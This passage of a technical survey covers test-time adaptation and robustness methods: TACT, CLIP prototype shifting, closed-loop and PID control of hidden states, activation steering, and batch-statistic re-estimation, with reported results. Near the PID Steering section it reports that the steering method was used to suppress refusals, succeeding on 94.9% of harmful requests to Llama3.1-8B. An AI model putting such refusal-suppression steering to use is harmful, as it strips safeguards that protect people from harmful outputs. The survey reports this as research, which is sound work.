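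With two classes, the model is right if the margin, the correct class's score minus the other's, is positive. Before trimming, the margin is R + K, where R comes from the directions that TACT removes and K from those it keeps. After trimming, it is K, leaving aside the averaging of prototypes.

| Bus | Features | R | K | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the dark, with a typical shape | (1, −1) | −4 | 2 | −2, wrong | 2, right |
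| In sunshine, with an unusual shape | (−0.5, 1) | 4 | −1 | 3, right | −1, wrong |

Trimming corrects an error if the kept directions favour the correct class (K is positive) but the removed directions favour the wrong class more strongly (R is negative and larger in size). It causes an error if the kept directions favour the wrong class and only the removed ones made the prediction right. If both favour the correct class, the prediction stays right.

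Liu and colleagues prove the condition for correcting an error. They also give conditions for keeping a correct answer, partly by comparison with an ideal boundary that ignores non-causal features and is always right. Nobody can check these conditions on an unlabelled input, because the signs of R and K depend on its true class. The proofs leave out the averaging of prototypes.

The results depend heavily on the choice of alterations. Principal component analysis finds whatever varies most, whether or not the class depends on it. When Liu and colleagues varied the colours of photographs in ImageNet-V2, a newer test set for ImageNet, accuracy fell from 63.0% to 61.9%. Colour often helps to identify an object, such as a strawberry. With a standard mixture of image operations, accuracy rose from 63.0% to 63.3%.

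A similar problem arose with Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from several hospitals. With general image operations, removing the direction of greatest variation lowered accuracy, probably because that direction contained signs of a tumour. Liu and colleagues therefore removed only later directions, which raised accuracy from 62.3% to as much as 79.7%. They could discover this only by testing on labelled data.

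### TACT's results

The next table gives the main results, with alterations chosen for each dataset. The scores are accuracies except for Birdcalls, where they are F1 scores averaged over species. CivilComments is a collection of online comments that a model sorts into toxic and non-toxic, and its score is the accuracy on the group of comments where the model does worst. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's classes. TACT-adapt uses TACT's predictions as pseudo-labels to update the model's weights.

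| Dataset | No adjustment | T3A | TACT | Best of seven other weight-updating methods | TACT-adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birdcalls | 22.7 | 26.2 | 31.1 | 27.4 | 31.3 |
| Camelyon17 | 62.3 | 70.0 | 70.2 | 83.0 | 83.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.4 | 56.4 | 71.8 | 56.6 | 72.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 41.8 | 41.8 | 43.6 | 48.8 | 48.8 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 63.0 | 62.9 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 63.4 |

TACT helped most when its users knew the source of the shift. In the CivilComments training data, toxic comments were more likely to mention certain demographic groups. To target this association, Liu and colleagues made their copies by adding harmless sentences that mention those groups. They did not know the source of the shift in the two ImageNet datasets, where TACT gained 1.8 and 0.4 points. On Camelyon17, TACT did no better than T3A, which needs no knowledge of the shift, and updating the weights gained far more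 than either method.

The gain on CivilComments also depends on the model. The table's result is for DistilBERT, a small language model. With the larger BERT, the score was already 67.6% without adjustment, and TACT raised it only to 69.8%. The gains on Birdcalls, Camelyon17 and CivilComments are also smaller for models already trained with the same alterations.

All these figures are best cases, because Liu and colleagues used test labels to choose every method's settings, including the number of directions TACT removes. They recommend using a small labelled sample of test data to choose the alterations. This is sensible, but it means that in practice TACT needs either a few labels or a good idea of what has changed.

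TACT works almost equally well on single images and large batches because it finds the directions separately for each input. However, it is much slower than T3A. TACT took 112 seconds to process the 724 Birdcalls recordings with 128 copies of each, while T3A took 8 seconds.

### Prototypes made from text

CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions, instead makes its prototypes from text. One network turns images into feature vectors, and another does the same for text. To recognise buses, a user enters "a photo of a bus", and the resulting text vector serves as the class prototype. The model compares each image's vector with the prototypes by cosine similarity, so a user can add a class without further training.

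Researchers have tried shifting both the text prototypes and the image features. TPS makes altered copies of each test image and keeps those with the most confident predictions. Without changing either of CLIP's networks, it then adds a small vector to each text prototype to make the average prediction for these copies more confident.

Han, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Potential of All Test Samples*, shift the image features instead. Their method, MS-TTA, moves each feature vector v towards its k nearest neighbours among earlier test images. It computes

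(1 − α)v + (α/k) × (sum of the k neighbours)

and scales the result to length 1. For example, let v be (0.6, 0.8), with neighbours at (0.8, 0.6) and (0.96, 0.28) and α = 0.8. The new vector is about (0.85, 0.53), so an image that was closer to the lorry prototype at (0, 1) is now closer to the bus prototype at (1, 0). MS-TTA compares this vector with a cache, a store of earlier shifted features and their pseudo-labels, and adds the resulting scores to CLIP's own. The cache holds only features with confident predictions, but the shift applies to every image.

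MS-TTA raised CLIP's average accuracy from 59.4% to 65.7% on four variants of ImageNet, and from 64.6% to 69.5% on ten other datasets. Most of the improvement came from the cache. Shifting the features added only 0.8 and 0.9 points, respectively, over a similar cache of unshifted features, and nearly half of the 0.9-point gain came from a single dataset of satellite images. MS-TTA also cut the speed from 82 images per second to 10. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaces the cache with a single prototype for each class, which avoids discarding informative images.

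Published gains are hard to compare because researchers use different text prompts and settings. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 methods under the same conditions. The table gives average accuracies for some of them. ZERO takes a vote among the confident predictions for copies of an image, without changing prototypes or features. BoostAdapter uses a cache, and BCA updates its estimates of the classes from its own predictions.

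| Method | Four ImageNet variants | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted CLIP | 57.2% | 25.5% |
| TPS | 63.0% | 27.4% |
| ZERO | 60.9% | 23.0% |
| BoostAdapter | 58.7% | 28.0% |
| BCA | 57.6% | 3.9% |

ZERO's gain on the ImageNet variants is about two thirds of TPS's, so much of the benefit may come from the altered copies rather than from shifting the prototypes. Huang and colleagues also found that TPS gained 7.5 points from using more copies but less than 0.8 points from optimising the shift for more than one step. On corrupted images, all the gains were small and BCA collapsed. BoostAdapter gained only 1.5 points on the ImageNet variants, compared with the 6.1 that Han and colleagues list. MS-TTA uses a similar cache, so its gain might also shrink under these conditions.

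A stronger starting model leaves less for TPS to correct. In *The Illusion of Progress?*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) applied several methods to SigLIP, which is similar to CLIP but more accurate. TPS raised SigLIP's average accuracy on the four ImageNet variants from 67.3% to 72.2%. Most of that gain came from ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an older classifier misclassified them. The average gain on the other three variants was 2.0 points. On ten datasets that mostly require finer distinctions, such as those between aircraft models or flower species, average accuracy fell from 73.9% to 73.7%. Sheng and colleagues also found that gains in accuracy often make a model less trustworthy in other respects, such as how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

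## How does a controller correct a network's hidden states?

A controller can work at every layer of a network, unlike class prototypes, which work at the end. During inference, it measures how far the hidden state is from the states that clean training data produce at the same layer, then adds a correction before passing the state on. It does not need to predict the input's class to make this correction.

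### A network as a moving system

Control engineers describe a drone or a chemical plant by its state, a list of numbers that changes over time. A network fits the same description, with layers in place of time steps. The input is the state x₀, and layer t turns xₜ into xₜ₊₁ = fₜ(xₜ), where fₜ includes the learned weights.

A heating system on a timer follows the same programme however cold the room is, which engineers call open-loop control. A thermostat measures the temperature and reacts to it, which makes it a closed-loop, or feedback, controller. Chen, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-Loop Control*, treat trained weights as open-loop control because they stay the same for every input. Their method, CLC-NN, adds feedback in the form of a correction uₜ that depends on the state:

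xₜ₊₁ = fₜ(xₜ + uₜ).

CLC-NN steers hidden states toward a region rather than a single target like a thermostat's set temperature. It does this because nobody knows which hidden states the clean original of an attacked or damaged photograph would have produced.

### Learning where clean states lie

The method relies on the manifold hypothesis, the idea that real data occupy only a small, low-dimensional part of the space of possible inputs. For example, a CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers, but most such lists look like static. Hidden states should likewise occupy a low-dimensional part of their space.

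CLC-NN learns one such region for each of several layers, using only clean training images. The linear version uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which clean states vary most, and keeps enough of them to account for 99% of the variation. TACT also uses principal component analysis, but it removes the directions in which altered copies of an input vary most. The nonlinear version of CLC-NN uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a state into a shorter list of numbers and then rebuilds it. After training on clean states, the autoencoder rebuilds them well and unfamiliar states badly. If Eₜ(x) is the projected or rebuilt version of a state x, then ‖Eₜ(x) − x‖ measures how far x lies from the region.

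Suppose a vehicle classifier computes a window score and an outline score, which are always equal in clean photographs, so clean states lie on a diagonal line. The classifier labels a vehicle a bus if the window score is above 5. An attacker moves a bus from (7, 7) to (4, 10), and the classifier labels it a lorry. A full correction by the controller moves the state to the nearest point on the line, (7, 7), which restores the right label. But if fog halves both scores, the bus moves to (3.5, 3.5), which is still on the line. The controller therefore makes no correction, and the classifier labels the bus a lorry.

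### Choosing the corrections

Let Dₜ(x) be the distance of a state x from the region at layer t. In a network of T layers, the controller looks for the corrections that minimise

Σₜ [Dₜ(xₜ + uₜ)² + c‖uₜ‖²],

where c sets the penalty on large corrections. No term rewards the right answer, because nobody knows the label at inference. The method assumes that the network is more likely to classify a state correctly if it is closer to the region.

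A correction at one layer changes every later state, so CLC-NN chooses all of them together:

1. Set every correction to zero.
2. In a forward pass, run the input through the network with the current corrections and record each state and its cost.
3. In a backward pass, work from the last layer to the first and calculate how a small change in each state would affect the total cost from that layer onwards.
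4. Change each correction slightly in the direction that lowers the total.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds.

Like GTRANS, CLC-NN thus applies gradient descent to something other than the weights. The backward pass computes a vector pₜ for each layer from the one after it:

pₜ = Jₜᵀpₜ₊₁ − ∇Lₜ.

Here Jₜ is the matrix of the layer's derivatives, and ∇Lₜ is the gradient of that layer's own cost. The calculation starts from p_T = 0 because no cost arises after the last layer. The procedure comes from Pontryagin's maximum principle, a classical theorem about the best way to steer a system.

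A clean input lies close to the regions, so its corrections stay small. The drawback is that n rounds take roughly n times as long as ordinary inference. In a demonstration with two-dimensional data, Chen and colleagues used 1,000 rounds to raise accuracy on attacked points from 86% to 100%.

### How much error remains in the linear case

The remaining error has a simple formula if every layer is linear and every region is a subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin. The initial disturbance z is the sum of z∥, which lies inside the region, and z⊥, which is at right angles to it.

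Suppose the outside part has length e and the controller shortens it by v. At that layer, the controller minimizes (e − v)² + cv², which gives v = e/(1 + c). The remaining length is ae, where a = c/(1 + c). The inside part adds nothing to the distance from the region, so the controller does not change it.

Suppose also that every layer is orthogonal, which means that it only rotates or reflects its input. Lengths and right angles then stay the same, so the outside part is still outside the region at the next layer, where the controller multiplies it by a again. After t layers, Pythagoras' theorem gives

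squared error = a^(2t)‖z⊥‖² + ‖z∥‖².

With c = 0.25, a is 0.2, and after two layers a^(2t) is 0.2⁴, or 0.0016. For a disturbance with a squared length of 1, if 90% of that squared length lies outside the region, the squared error falls to 0.0016 × 0.9 + 0.1, or about 0.10. If only 10% lies outside, it falls only to about 0.90. Chen and colleagues expect adversarial attacks to lie mostly outside. The fog in the example above lies entirely inside, so the controller removes none of the error it causes.

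A very small region would contain less of the disturbance, which seems better under the formula, but the derivation assumes that every clean state lies exactly in the region. If the region is too small for that, the controller also distorts clean inputs.

Real layers also stretch some directions and shrink others. For linear layers that are not orthogonal, Chen and colleagues prove only an upper bound, which grows with the amount of stretching.

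### CLC-NN's results

Chen and colleagues tested CLC-NN on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, a small image network. They used PGD, the multi-step attack from adversarial training, with three limits on the size of the change to the image, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that produces a wrong answer.

| Test images | No controller | Linear regions | Autoencoder regions |
|---|---|---|---|
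| Clean | 92% | 88% | 89% |
| PGD, size 2 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| PGD, size 4 | 0% | 31% | 19% |
| PGD, size 8 | 0% | 11% | 2% |
| Carlini–Wagner, size 8 | 0% | 76% | 79% |

The controller protects far better against Carlini–Wagner than against large PGD attacks, probably because Carlini–Wagner stops soon after the network's answer changes, so a small correction can change it back. On CIFAR-100, the linear controller lowered clean accuracy from 69% to 60% and raised accuracy under the smallest PGD attack from 0% to only 17%.

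Chen and colleagues also compared CLC-NN with a single projection of the input onto its region. CLC-NN scored 3 points lower on clean CIFAR-10 images but 43, 35 and 25 points higher under the three PGD attacks. The last two differences exceed the accuracies in the table, so they must come from a different network or setting.

The linear formula cannot explain the benefit of correcting hidden layers. If the layers were orthogonal, one full projection of the input would remove all the error outside the region, and later corrections would change nothing. Later corrections presumably help because real layers bend and stretch the remaining error until part of it leaves the region again.

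Adversarially trained networks gain less from a controller. A network trained on PGD attacks scored 74%, 63% and 40% under the three sizes of PGD without a controller, and 73%, 65% and 46% with one. Adding the controller lowered its accuracy on clean images from 83% to 80%. Chen and colleagues expected the smaller gain because they think adversarial training already keeps attacked images close to the region. Training on a weaker attack leaves more to correct. A network trained on FGSM, which changes the image in a single step, scored 1% under the smallest PGD attack without a controller and 60% with one. However, its accuracy under the smallest FGSM attack fell from 90% to 87% with the controller.

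An independent re-evaluation, using attacks adapted to the controller, later found far less protection than these figures suggest.

### Self-healing networks

Chen, Li and Zhang (2022) extended the method in *Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control* and compared it to computer chips that detect and correct their own manufacturing flaws. They also gave a geometric reason why returning a state to the region helps. A decision boundary may be far from the clean data along paths that stay inside the region, but very close along paths that leave it.

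For a randomly oriented linear boundary in a space of d dimensions, the shortest distance to the boundary is on average at most √(r/d) times the shortest distance within a region of r dimensions. If r is 100 and d is 10,000, an attacker who can leave the region needs a change at most a tenth as large, on average, as one who must stay inside it. Projecting the state back onto the region removes this advantage. Trained boundaries are not random, so the calculation only illustrates the effect.

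The new version is also faster, taking three rounds instead of the original procedure's thirty or so. It starts from the correction that would be best for each layer alone, rather than from zero. During each backward pass, it updates a layer's correction ten times before moving to the layer before it.

The autoencoders' training also changed. They learn to rebuild clean states and also to make the corrected network classify clean training images correctly. Five different networks used the same set of autoencoders.

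The next table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. Here the attacks can change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. An unaware attacker computes the attack on the network without its controller.

| Training and attacker | Clean accuracy, without → with controller | Robust accuracy, without → with controller |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, unaware attacker | 94.7% → 92.8% | 0% → 63.9% |
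| Adversarial, unaware attacker | 82.4% → 87.5% | 48.7% → 66.6% |
| Adversarial, aware attacker | 82.4% → 82.3% | 48.7% → 48.8% |

When the attacker knows about the controller, nearly all of the gain disappears. Two larger networks gained only 0.7 and 0.3 points in the same test. The comparison is not exact, because Chen and colleagues used simpler autoencoders in this test and trained them on attacked images.

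The rise in clean accuracy from 82.4% to 87.5% is surprising for a method that only returns states to a region. It may have happened because the autoencoders were trained with labels and so learned something about the classes that the network had not. Linear regions, which use no labels, lowered the same network's clean accuracy to 81.0%.

Accuracy also depends on the autoencoder's design. When Chen and colleagues used a different design for the standard network, clean accuracy fell from 92.8% to 83.0%, and robust accuracy against the unaware attacker fell from 63.9% to 40.3%. An autoencoder may also change a state that is already in the region. A linear projection leaves such a state unchanged, so projecting twice gives the same result as projecting once.

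For networks with nonlinear layers, Chen and colleagues prove a bound that holds only for small disturbances. It has an extra term that grows with the square of the disturbance and with the curvature of the layers and regions.

### PID control of language models

Repeated forward and backward passes are too slow for large language models. *PID Control-Based Self-Healing to Improve the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a formula that can largely be computed in advance. It also drew on PID control, a standard industrial method named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms.

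Cruise control shows what the three terms do. Suppose a car set to 100 km/h slows to 95 on a hill. The proportional term adds throttle in proportion to the 5 km/h gap. On its own, it never closes the gap completely, because without a gap it would add no throttle. The integral term adds up the gap over time, increasing the throttle until the gap is gone. The derivative term responds to how fast the gap is changing, and reduces the throttle as the car speeds up so that the car does not overshoot.

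In a language model, the controller learns three regions at each layer from clean training texts. They describe the hidden state, the sum of the states so far and the change since the previous layer. The cost at layer t is

½‖Q_P(xₜ + uₜ)‖² + ½‖Q_I(xₜ + uₜ + x₀ + … + xₜ₋₁)‖² + ½‖Q_D(xₜ + uₜ − xₜ₋₁)‖² + (c/2)‖uₜ‖²,

where each Q keeps only the part of a vector that lies outside the corresponding region. The proportional term is meant to correct a state that is unusual in itself, the integral term a build-up of small deviations, and the derivative term an unusual jump between layers.

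For linear, orthogonal layers, Chen and colleagues derive the solution

uₜ = −(1 − αₜ)Qxₜ, with αₜ = c/(1 + λₜ₊₁ + c).

Q combines the three operations. λₜ accounts for costs at later layers and is computed from λ_T = 0 and λₜ = c(1 + λₜ₊₁)/(1 + λₜ₊₁ + c). With c = 0.25 and two layers, λ₂ is 0, so α₁ is 0.2, the same as a in the earlier formula. Then λ₁ is 0.2 and α₀ is 0.25/1.45, or about 0.17. The controller corrects more strongly at the earlier layer because that also reduces the cost at the later one. The squared length of the outside part falls to 0.0012 times its original value, compared with 0.0016 when the correction at each layer minimizes only that layer's cost.

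These coefficients don't depend on the input, so inference needs only one forward pass. However, the derivation replaces the objective with a bound in which the earlier states appear only as constants. All three terms then act on the current state alone, so the integral term is no longer a sum and the derivative term no longer measures a change.

The derivation also assumes that the three regions are at right angles to one another, and wrongly concludes that the sum Q = Q_P + Q_I + Q_D is itself a projection. For example, the regions could be the three axes in three dimensions. The vector (1, 0, 0) lies in the first region, so Q_P turns it into zero, but Q_I and Q_D leave it unchanged, and their sum doubles it. Q doubles every other vector too, so the controller would treat every clean state as an error.

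The assumption does not hold in practice either. In the sixth layer of OPT-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, the three regions have 549, 298 and 1,535 dimensions. These add up to 2,382, but the whole space has only 2,048 dimensions, so the regions cannot all be at right angles to each other. The formula is correct for a single region, but for several different regions it is an approximation that only experiments can justify.

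### Results on altered text

In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues switch off the integral term and give the proportional and derivative terms equal weight. In tests on four models, adding the derivative term to the proportional one raised accuracy on attacked texts by an average of 2.35 points, while adding the integral term as well usually made results worse. They suggest that the integral term, which sums over layers, also accumulates noise.

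The next table shows OPT-1.3B's accuracy on SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The four attacks alter words, for example by replacing them with near-synonyms.

| Test texts | No controller | With controller |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| A2T | 49.2% | 63.3% |
| PSO | 48.0% | 60.1% |
| TextBugger | 17.6% | 41.8% |
| TextFooler | 16.6% | 44.7% |

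The gains were much smaller on ANLI, a collection of examples that people wrote to mislead earlier models. The controller raised the accuracy of another model, RoBERTa-large, by an average of 1.1 points on ANLI (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 2.1). The controller therefore seems to help more against edits that a program tailors to the model than with texts that are simply difficult.

The formula adds almost no delay. OPT-1.3B processed 10,000 texts in 123.5 seconds without a controller, 124.1 seconds with the formula and 757 seconds with the iterative method.

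Chen and colleagues also varied the size of the regions by changing how much of the variation among clean states each region had to contain. The table gives RoBERTa-large's accuracy on SNLI.

| Variation kept | Clean, formula | Clean, iterative | TextFooler, formula | TextFooler, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controller | 92.4% | 92.4% | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| 99% | 92.0% | 92.1% | 36.9% | 32.3% |
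| 95% | 86.5% | 91.7% | 48.8% | 37.1% |
| 90% | 66.4% | 90.5% | 47.1% | 41.4% |
| 85% | 44.5% | 86.5% | 40.5% | 42.0% |

Shrinking the regions increases protection at first, but it also distorts clean texts. When the regions are small, the iterative method, which does not assume orthogonal layers, preserves clean accuracy far better than the formula. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to the formula's assumptions. But users can choose the size of the regions, so comparing settings with the same clean accuracy is fairer. At 86.5% clean accuracy, the formula scores 48.8% against TextFooler and the iterative method scores 42.0%. The formula also does better against the other three attacks.

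### PID Steering: moving a model towards a chosen behaviour

Chen and colleagues suggest that a controller could also correct unwanted behaviour if its regions described the desired behaviour. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) uses PID control for a similar aim but without learning any regions. It builds on activation steering, which changes a model's hidden states, or activations, to make some behaviour more or less likely.

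To make a model less toxic, for example, one can record its average hidden state at layer k for toxic texts and for harmless ones. The harmless average minus the toxic average gives a vector r(k), and adding a multiple of it moves the model's states towards the harmless average. Nguyen and colleagues show that several existing steering methods amount to proportional control with r(k) as the error. Their method, PID Steering, uses

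u(k) = K_P r(k) + K_I Σⱼ r(j) + K_D[r(k) − r(k − 1)],

where the sum runs over the layers before k, and K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each term. Suppose the gap between the two averages is 4, 3 and 2 at three successive layers, measured along one direction. If the three strengths are 1, 0.1 and 0.05, the correction at the third layer is 2 + 0.7 − 0.05, or 2.65.

The integral term removes a steady error, as it does in cruise control. Suppose proportional steering halves the gap at each layer, but the layer then adds 1. The gap settles at 2, because half of 2 plus 1 is 2. An integral term keeps growing until it cancels the added 1, although the gap may first swing past zero. The derivative term dampens that swing. Nguyen and colleagues prove versions of these results under limits on the strengths of the terms. But the integral result describes what happens after many layers, and most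 language models have only a few dozen.

CLC-NN calculates a correction from each test input's own hidden states. In the toxicity experiments, PID Steering uses feedback only in advance, when it builds its steering vectors. It works layer by layer, steering one layer before measuring the average gap at the next. Every later prompt receives the same vectors, so the method cannot detect a distribution shift or leave an input alone when it needs no correction.

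It reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.17% to 0.51% for Gemma2-2B, a small model from Google, and from 5.80% to 0.72% for Meta's Llama3-8B. Most of this reduction comes from proportional control. Mean-AcT, the proportional method this version builds on, had already reached 0.68% and 1.21%, and the further gains are about as large as the variation between runs. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 53.1% to 51.3% for Gemma2-2B and from 65.3% to 64.5% for Llama3-8B.

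The same method can move a model towards harmful behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues used it to suppress refusals, and the attack succeeded on 94.9% of harmful requests to Llama3.1-8B, compared with 93.3% for the corresponding proportional method.

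## On which ordinary shifts does test-time adjustment help, and on which does it harm?

CLC-NN learns a region of clean states for each layer. Another correction, which takes much less computation, matches only each feature's mean and variance. Because it is so simple, researchers can work out exactly which shifts it undoes, and they have tested it on many non-adversarial shifts.

### Re-estimating batch statistics

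Many image networks use batch normalisation, which replaces each feature x with

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε),

where μ and σ² are the feature's mean and variance, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network then multiplies x̂ by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. During training, μ and σ² come from the current batch. After training, most programs fix them at averages from the training data. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, instead recomputed them on each batch of test inputs, which takes one changed line of code.

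In the fog example, the clear-day scores of 8 for buses and 2 for lorries have a mean of 5 and a variance of 9, so normalisation turns them into +1 and −1, with the boundary at 0. Normalising the foggy scores of 4 and 1 with these stored clear-day statistics gives −0.33 and −1.33, both below the boundary. Using the foggy batch's own mean of 2.5 and variance of 2.25 gives +1 and −1 again.

The correction is perfect here because fog changes every score x to ax + b with the same a and b. Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, point out that re-estimation exactly reverses any change of this form, provided a and b are the same for every image and every position within it. Changes of style and texture often come close to this form. For example, if a network treats green as a sign of a frog and every test image turns greener, only unusually green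 images count as evidence of a frog once re-estimation subtracts the new mean. In their tests, re-estimation raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 38.1% to 46.9%.

### Tent and EATA

Tent also re-estimates the batch statistics, but after each batch it updates the normalisation layers' scales and offsets too, taking one gradient step to reduce the average entropy of the predictions (−Σ p log p for each prediction). With two classes, entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.33 when the probabilities change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.1.

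EATA makes the same kind of update but leaves out inputs with uncertain predictions and inputs whose predictions resemble the average of earlier ones. It also penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the original task. ETA is EATA without this penalty.

### Gains and losses in 75 conditions

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, compared the three methods on all 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C at all five severities. They used 10,000 images per condition, in batches of 200, and restarted from the source model each time. The table gives the average gains in percentage points.

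| Corruptions | Re-estimated statistics | Tent | EATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 25.9 | 28.0 | 26.1 |
| Blur | 14.4 | 15.4 | 14.5 |
| Digital, such as JPEG compression | 7.3 | 8.4 | 7.3 |
| Weather | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| All 75 conditions | 12.2 | 13.3 | 12.3 |

The methods helped more when the source model did worse. Tent raised accuracy by 4.0 points at the lowest severity and 24.9 at the highest. Under the strongest impulse noise, the hardest condition, it raised accuracy from 27.1% to 67.0%. Re-estimation alone reached 63.7% there, and it accounted for about nine tenths of Tent's gain across all conditions.

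Tent lowered accuracy in 6 conditions, and the other two methods did so in 7. All these conditions were mild changes of brightness, fog, contrast or focus, on which the source model already scored at least 90%. The losses were small. At the lowest severity of brightness, for example, Tent lost 1.14 points and re-estimation lost 0.79. A user who expects strong noise would accept that risk, but one whose images are mostly clean might not.

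EATA's accuracy differed from that of plain re-estimation by only 0.09 points on average, probably because of its similarity limit. EATA skips an input if the cosine similarity between the input's class probabilities and the running average exceeds 0.05. With ten equally common classes, that average is about 0.1 for each class, and even a fully confident prediction has a similarity to it of 1/√10, or 0.32. EATA would therefore skip nearly every input. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the similarity is only 0.03, so confident predictions fall below the limit. In the comparison with CAFA on ImageNet-C, EATA did far better than re-estimation.

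Guha Majumdar and Saha tested only one network, a Wide ResNet, on one dataset, and the pattern of harm does not fully hold elsewhere. Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) tested ResNet-50 on the highest severity of ImageNet-C in *Tempora*. Re-estimation raised accuracy on brightened images from 59.1% to 65.3%, but lowered it on out-of-focus images from 17.9% to 15.1%. The source model was already doing badly on the out-of-focus images, so re-estimation can also do harm when initial accuracy is low.

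### Changed class proportions

Corruption benchmarks leave out many of the shifts that occur in use. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) compared ten algorithms on a wider range of shifts. It found harm under label shift, correlated arrival order and spurious cues, and on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for CIFAR-10. Later work has explained several of these failures and partly solved some of them.

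As in the motorway example, label shift moves the mean of a feature even though each class looks the same as before. Burns and Steinhardt give an example with two equally common classes, whose features are normally distributed around −2 and +2 with variance 1. A boundary at 0 misclassifies 2.3% of inputs. If the lower class grows to seven eighths of the data, the overall mean falls to −1.5. Re-estimation moves it back to 0, which shifts the mean of the lower class from −2 to −0.5, and the boundary then misclassifies about 27% of inputs.

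The extreme case is a batch with only one class. On CIFAR-10-C, re-estimation gave 83.6% accuracy with all ten classes present but less than 50% with one. Burns and Steinhardt partly remedied this by using the stored statistics in the last 16 of the network's 37 normalisation layers. Accuracy then stayed high even with a single class. Using the stored statistics in the first layers instead did not help. The early layers respond to edges and colours, which all classes share, while the later ones respond to features of particular classes.

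### Small batches

A small batch gives a poor estimate of the mean and variance. In the fog example, a batch of one bus has a mean of 4 and a variance of 0, so normalisation moves the bus to 0, on the boundary, as it would a lorry. Image networks are less sensitive to batch size because they measure each feature at many positions in an image.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, found that ResNet-50 needed about 8 images per batch before re-estimation beat the source model on ImageNet-C. Most of the benefit arrived by 16 to 32 images. To make smaller batches usable, they blended the stored mean μₛ with the test mean μₜ:

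μ̄ = (N μₛ + n μₜ) / (N + n).

Here n is the number of test images and N sets how much weight the training data get. They blended the variances in the same way. With N = 16, a single foggy bus moves the mean only from 5 to 4.94, too little to correct its label, but this does no damage. Sixteen foggy vehicles, half of them buses, move the mean to 3.75, enough to put the buses back above the boundary.

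With N = 16, adjustment improved ResNet-50's results on ImageNet-C even when it used a single image at a time. With batches of 8 and a well-chosen N, accuracy rose from 39.2% to 48.6%, close to the 50.7% that re-estimation reached with all 50,000 images.

Nado and colleagues found little further benefit from using more than about 100 images. They also calculated the statistics on the first batch of each corruption and reused them for all later batches, which lowered performance only slightly. So as long as conditions stay the same, a user can collect one good batch and then process images one at a time. Each prediction then no longer depends on which other images share its batch.

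Larger batches have a drawback for Tent. It makes one update per batch, so for 10,000 images it makes 313 updates with batches of 32 but only 20 with batches of 512. In tests by Guha Majumdar and Saha on six corruptions, Tent's accuracy rose from 83.8% with batches of 32 to 85.1% with batches of 128, then fell to 84.8% with batches of 512. Re-estimation alone kept improving over the same batch sizes, from 82.3% to 83.4% and then 83.6%. Fewer updates are a plausible cause of Tent's drop, but Guha Majumdar and Saha did not vary the number of updates separately from batch size.

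### Inputs that arrive in a correlated order

Classes can appear equally often in a test stream but still arrive grouped together. Each batch then has its own label shift, and a method that updates weights trains on one imbalanced batch after another. This happened with Tent when Gao and colleagues sorted ImageNet-C by class.

Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, tested newer methods on such streams, with a few classes dominating each batch and the corruptions changing gradually. They ran the whole series of corruptions 20 times, much as the same lighting recurs every day for a surveillance camera. The table gives error rates on the first and last passes.

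| Method | CIFAR-10-C, first pass | CIFAR-10-C, 20th pass | ImageNet-C, first pass | ImageNet-C, 20th pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| EATA | 81.6% | 89.4% | 60.4% | 99.0% |
| RoTTA | 24.6% | 70.3% | 68.3% | 99.6% |
| TRIBE | 15.3% | 18.0% | 63.6% | 99.9% |
| RDumb | 31.1% | 32.4% | 72.2% | 73.1% |
| PeTTA | 24.3% | 23.0% | 65.3% | 60.2% |

On CIFAR-10-C, EATA nearly doubled the source model's error on the first pass. RoTTA, a method designed for correlated streams, cut the error to 24.6%. It learns from a small memory balanced across predicted classes, rather than from the latest batch alone. Earlier methods generally handled correlated order poorly, but it no longer has to cause harm on a short stream.

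### Long streams

A different failure appears in the later passes. RoTTA and TRIBE begin well on ImageNet-C but get almost every answer wrong by the end. Hoang and colleagues explain this with a simple classifier that stores an estimate of each class's mean. After every batch, it sets each estimate to 95% of the old value plus 5% of the average of the inputs it has just assigned to that class.

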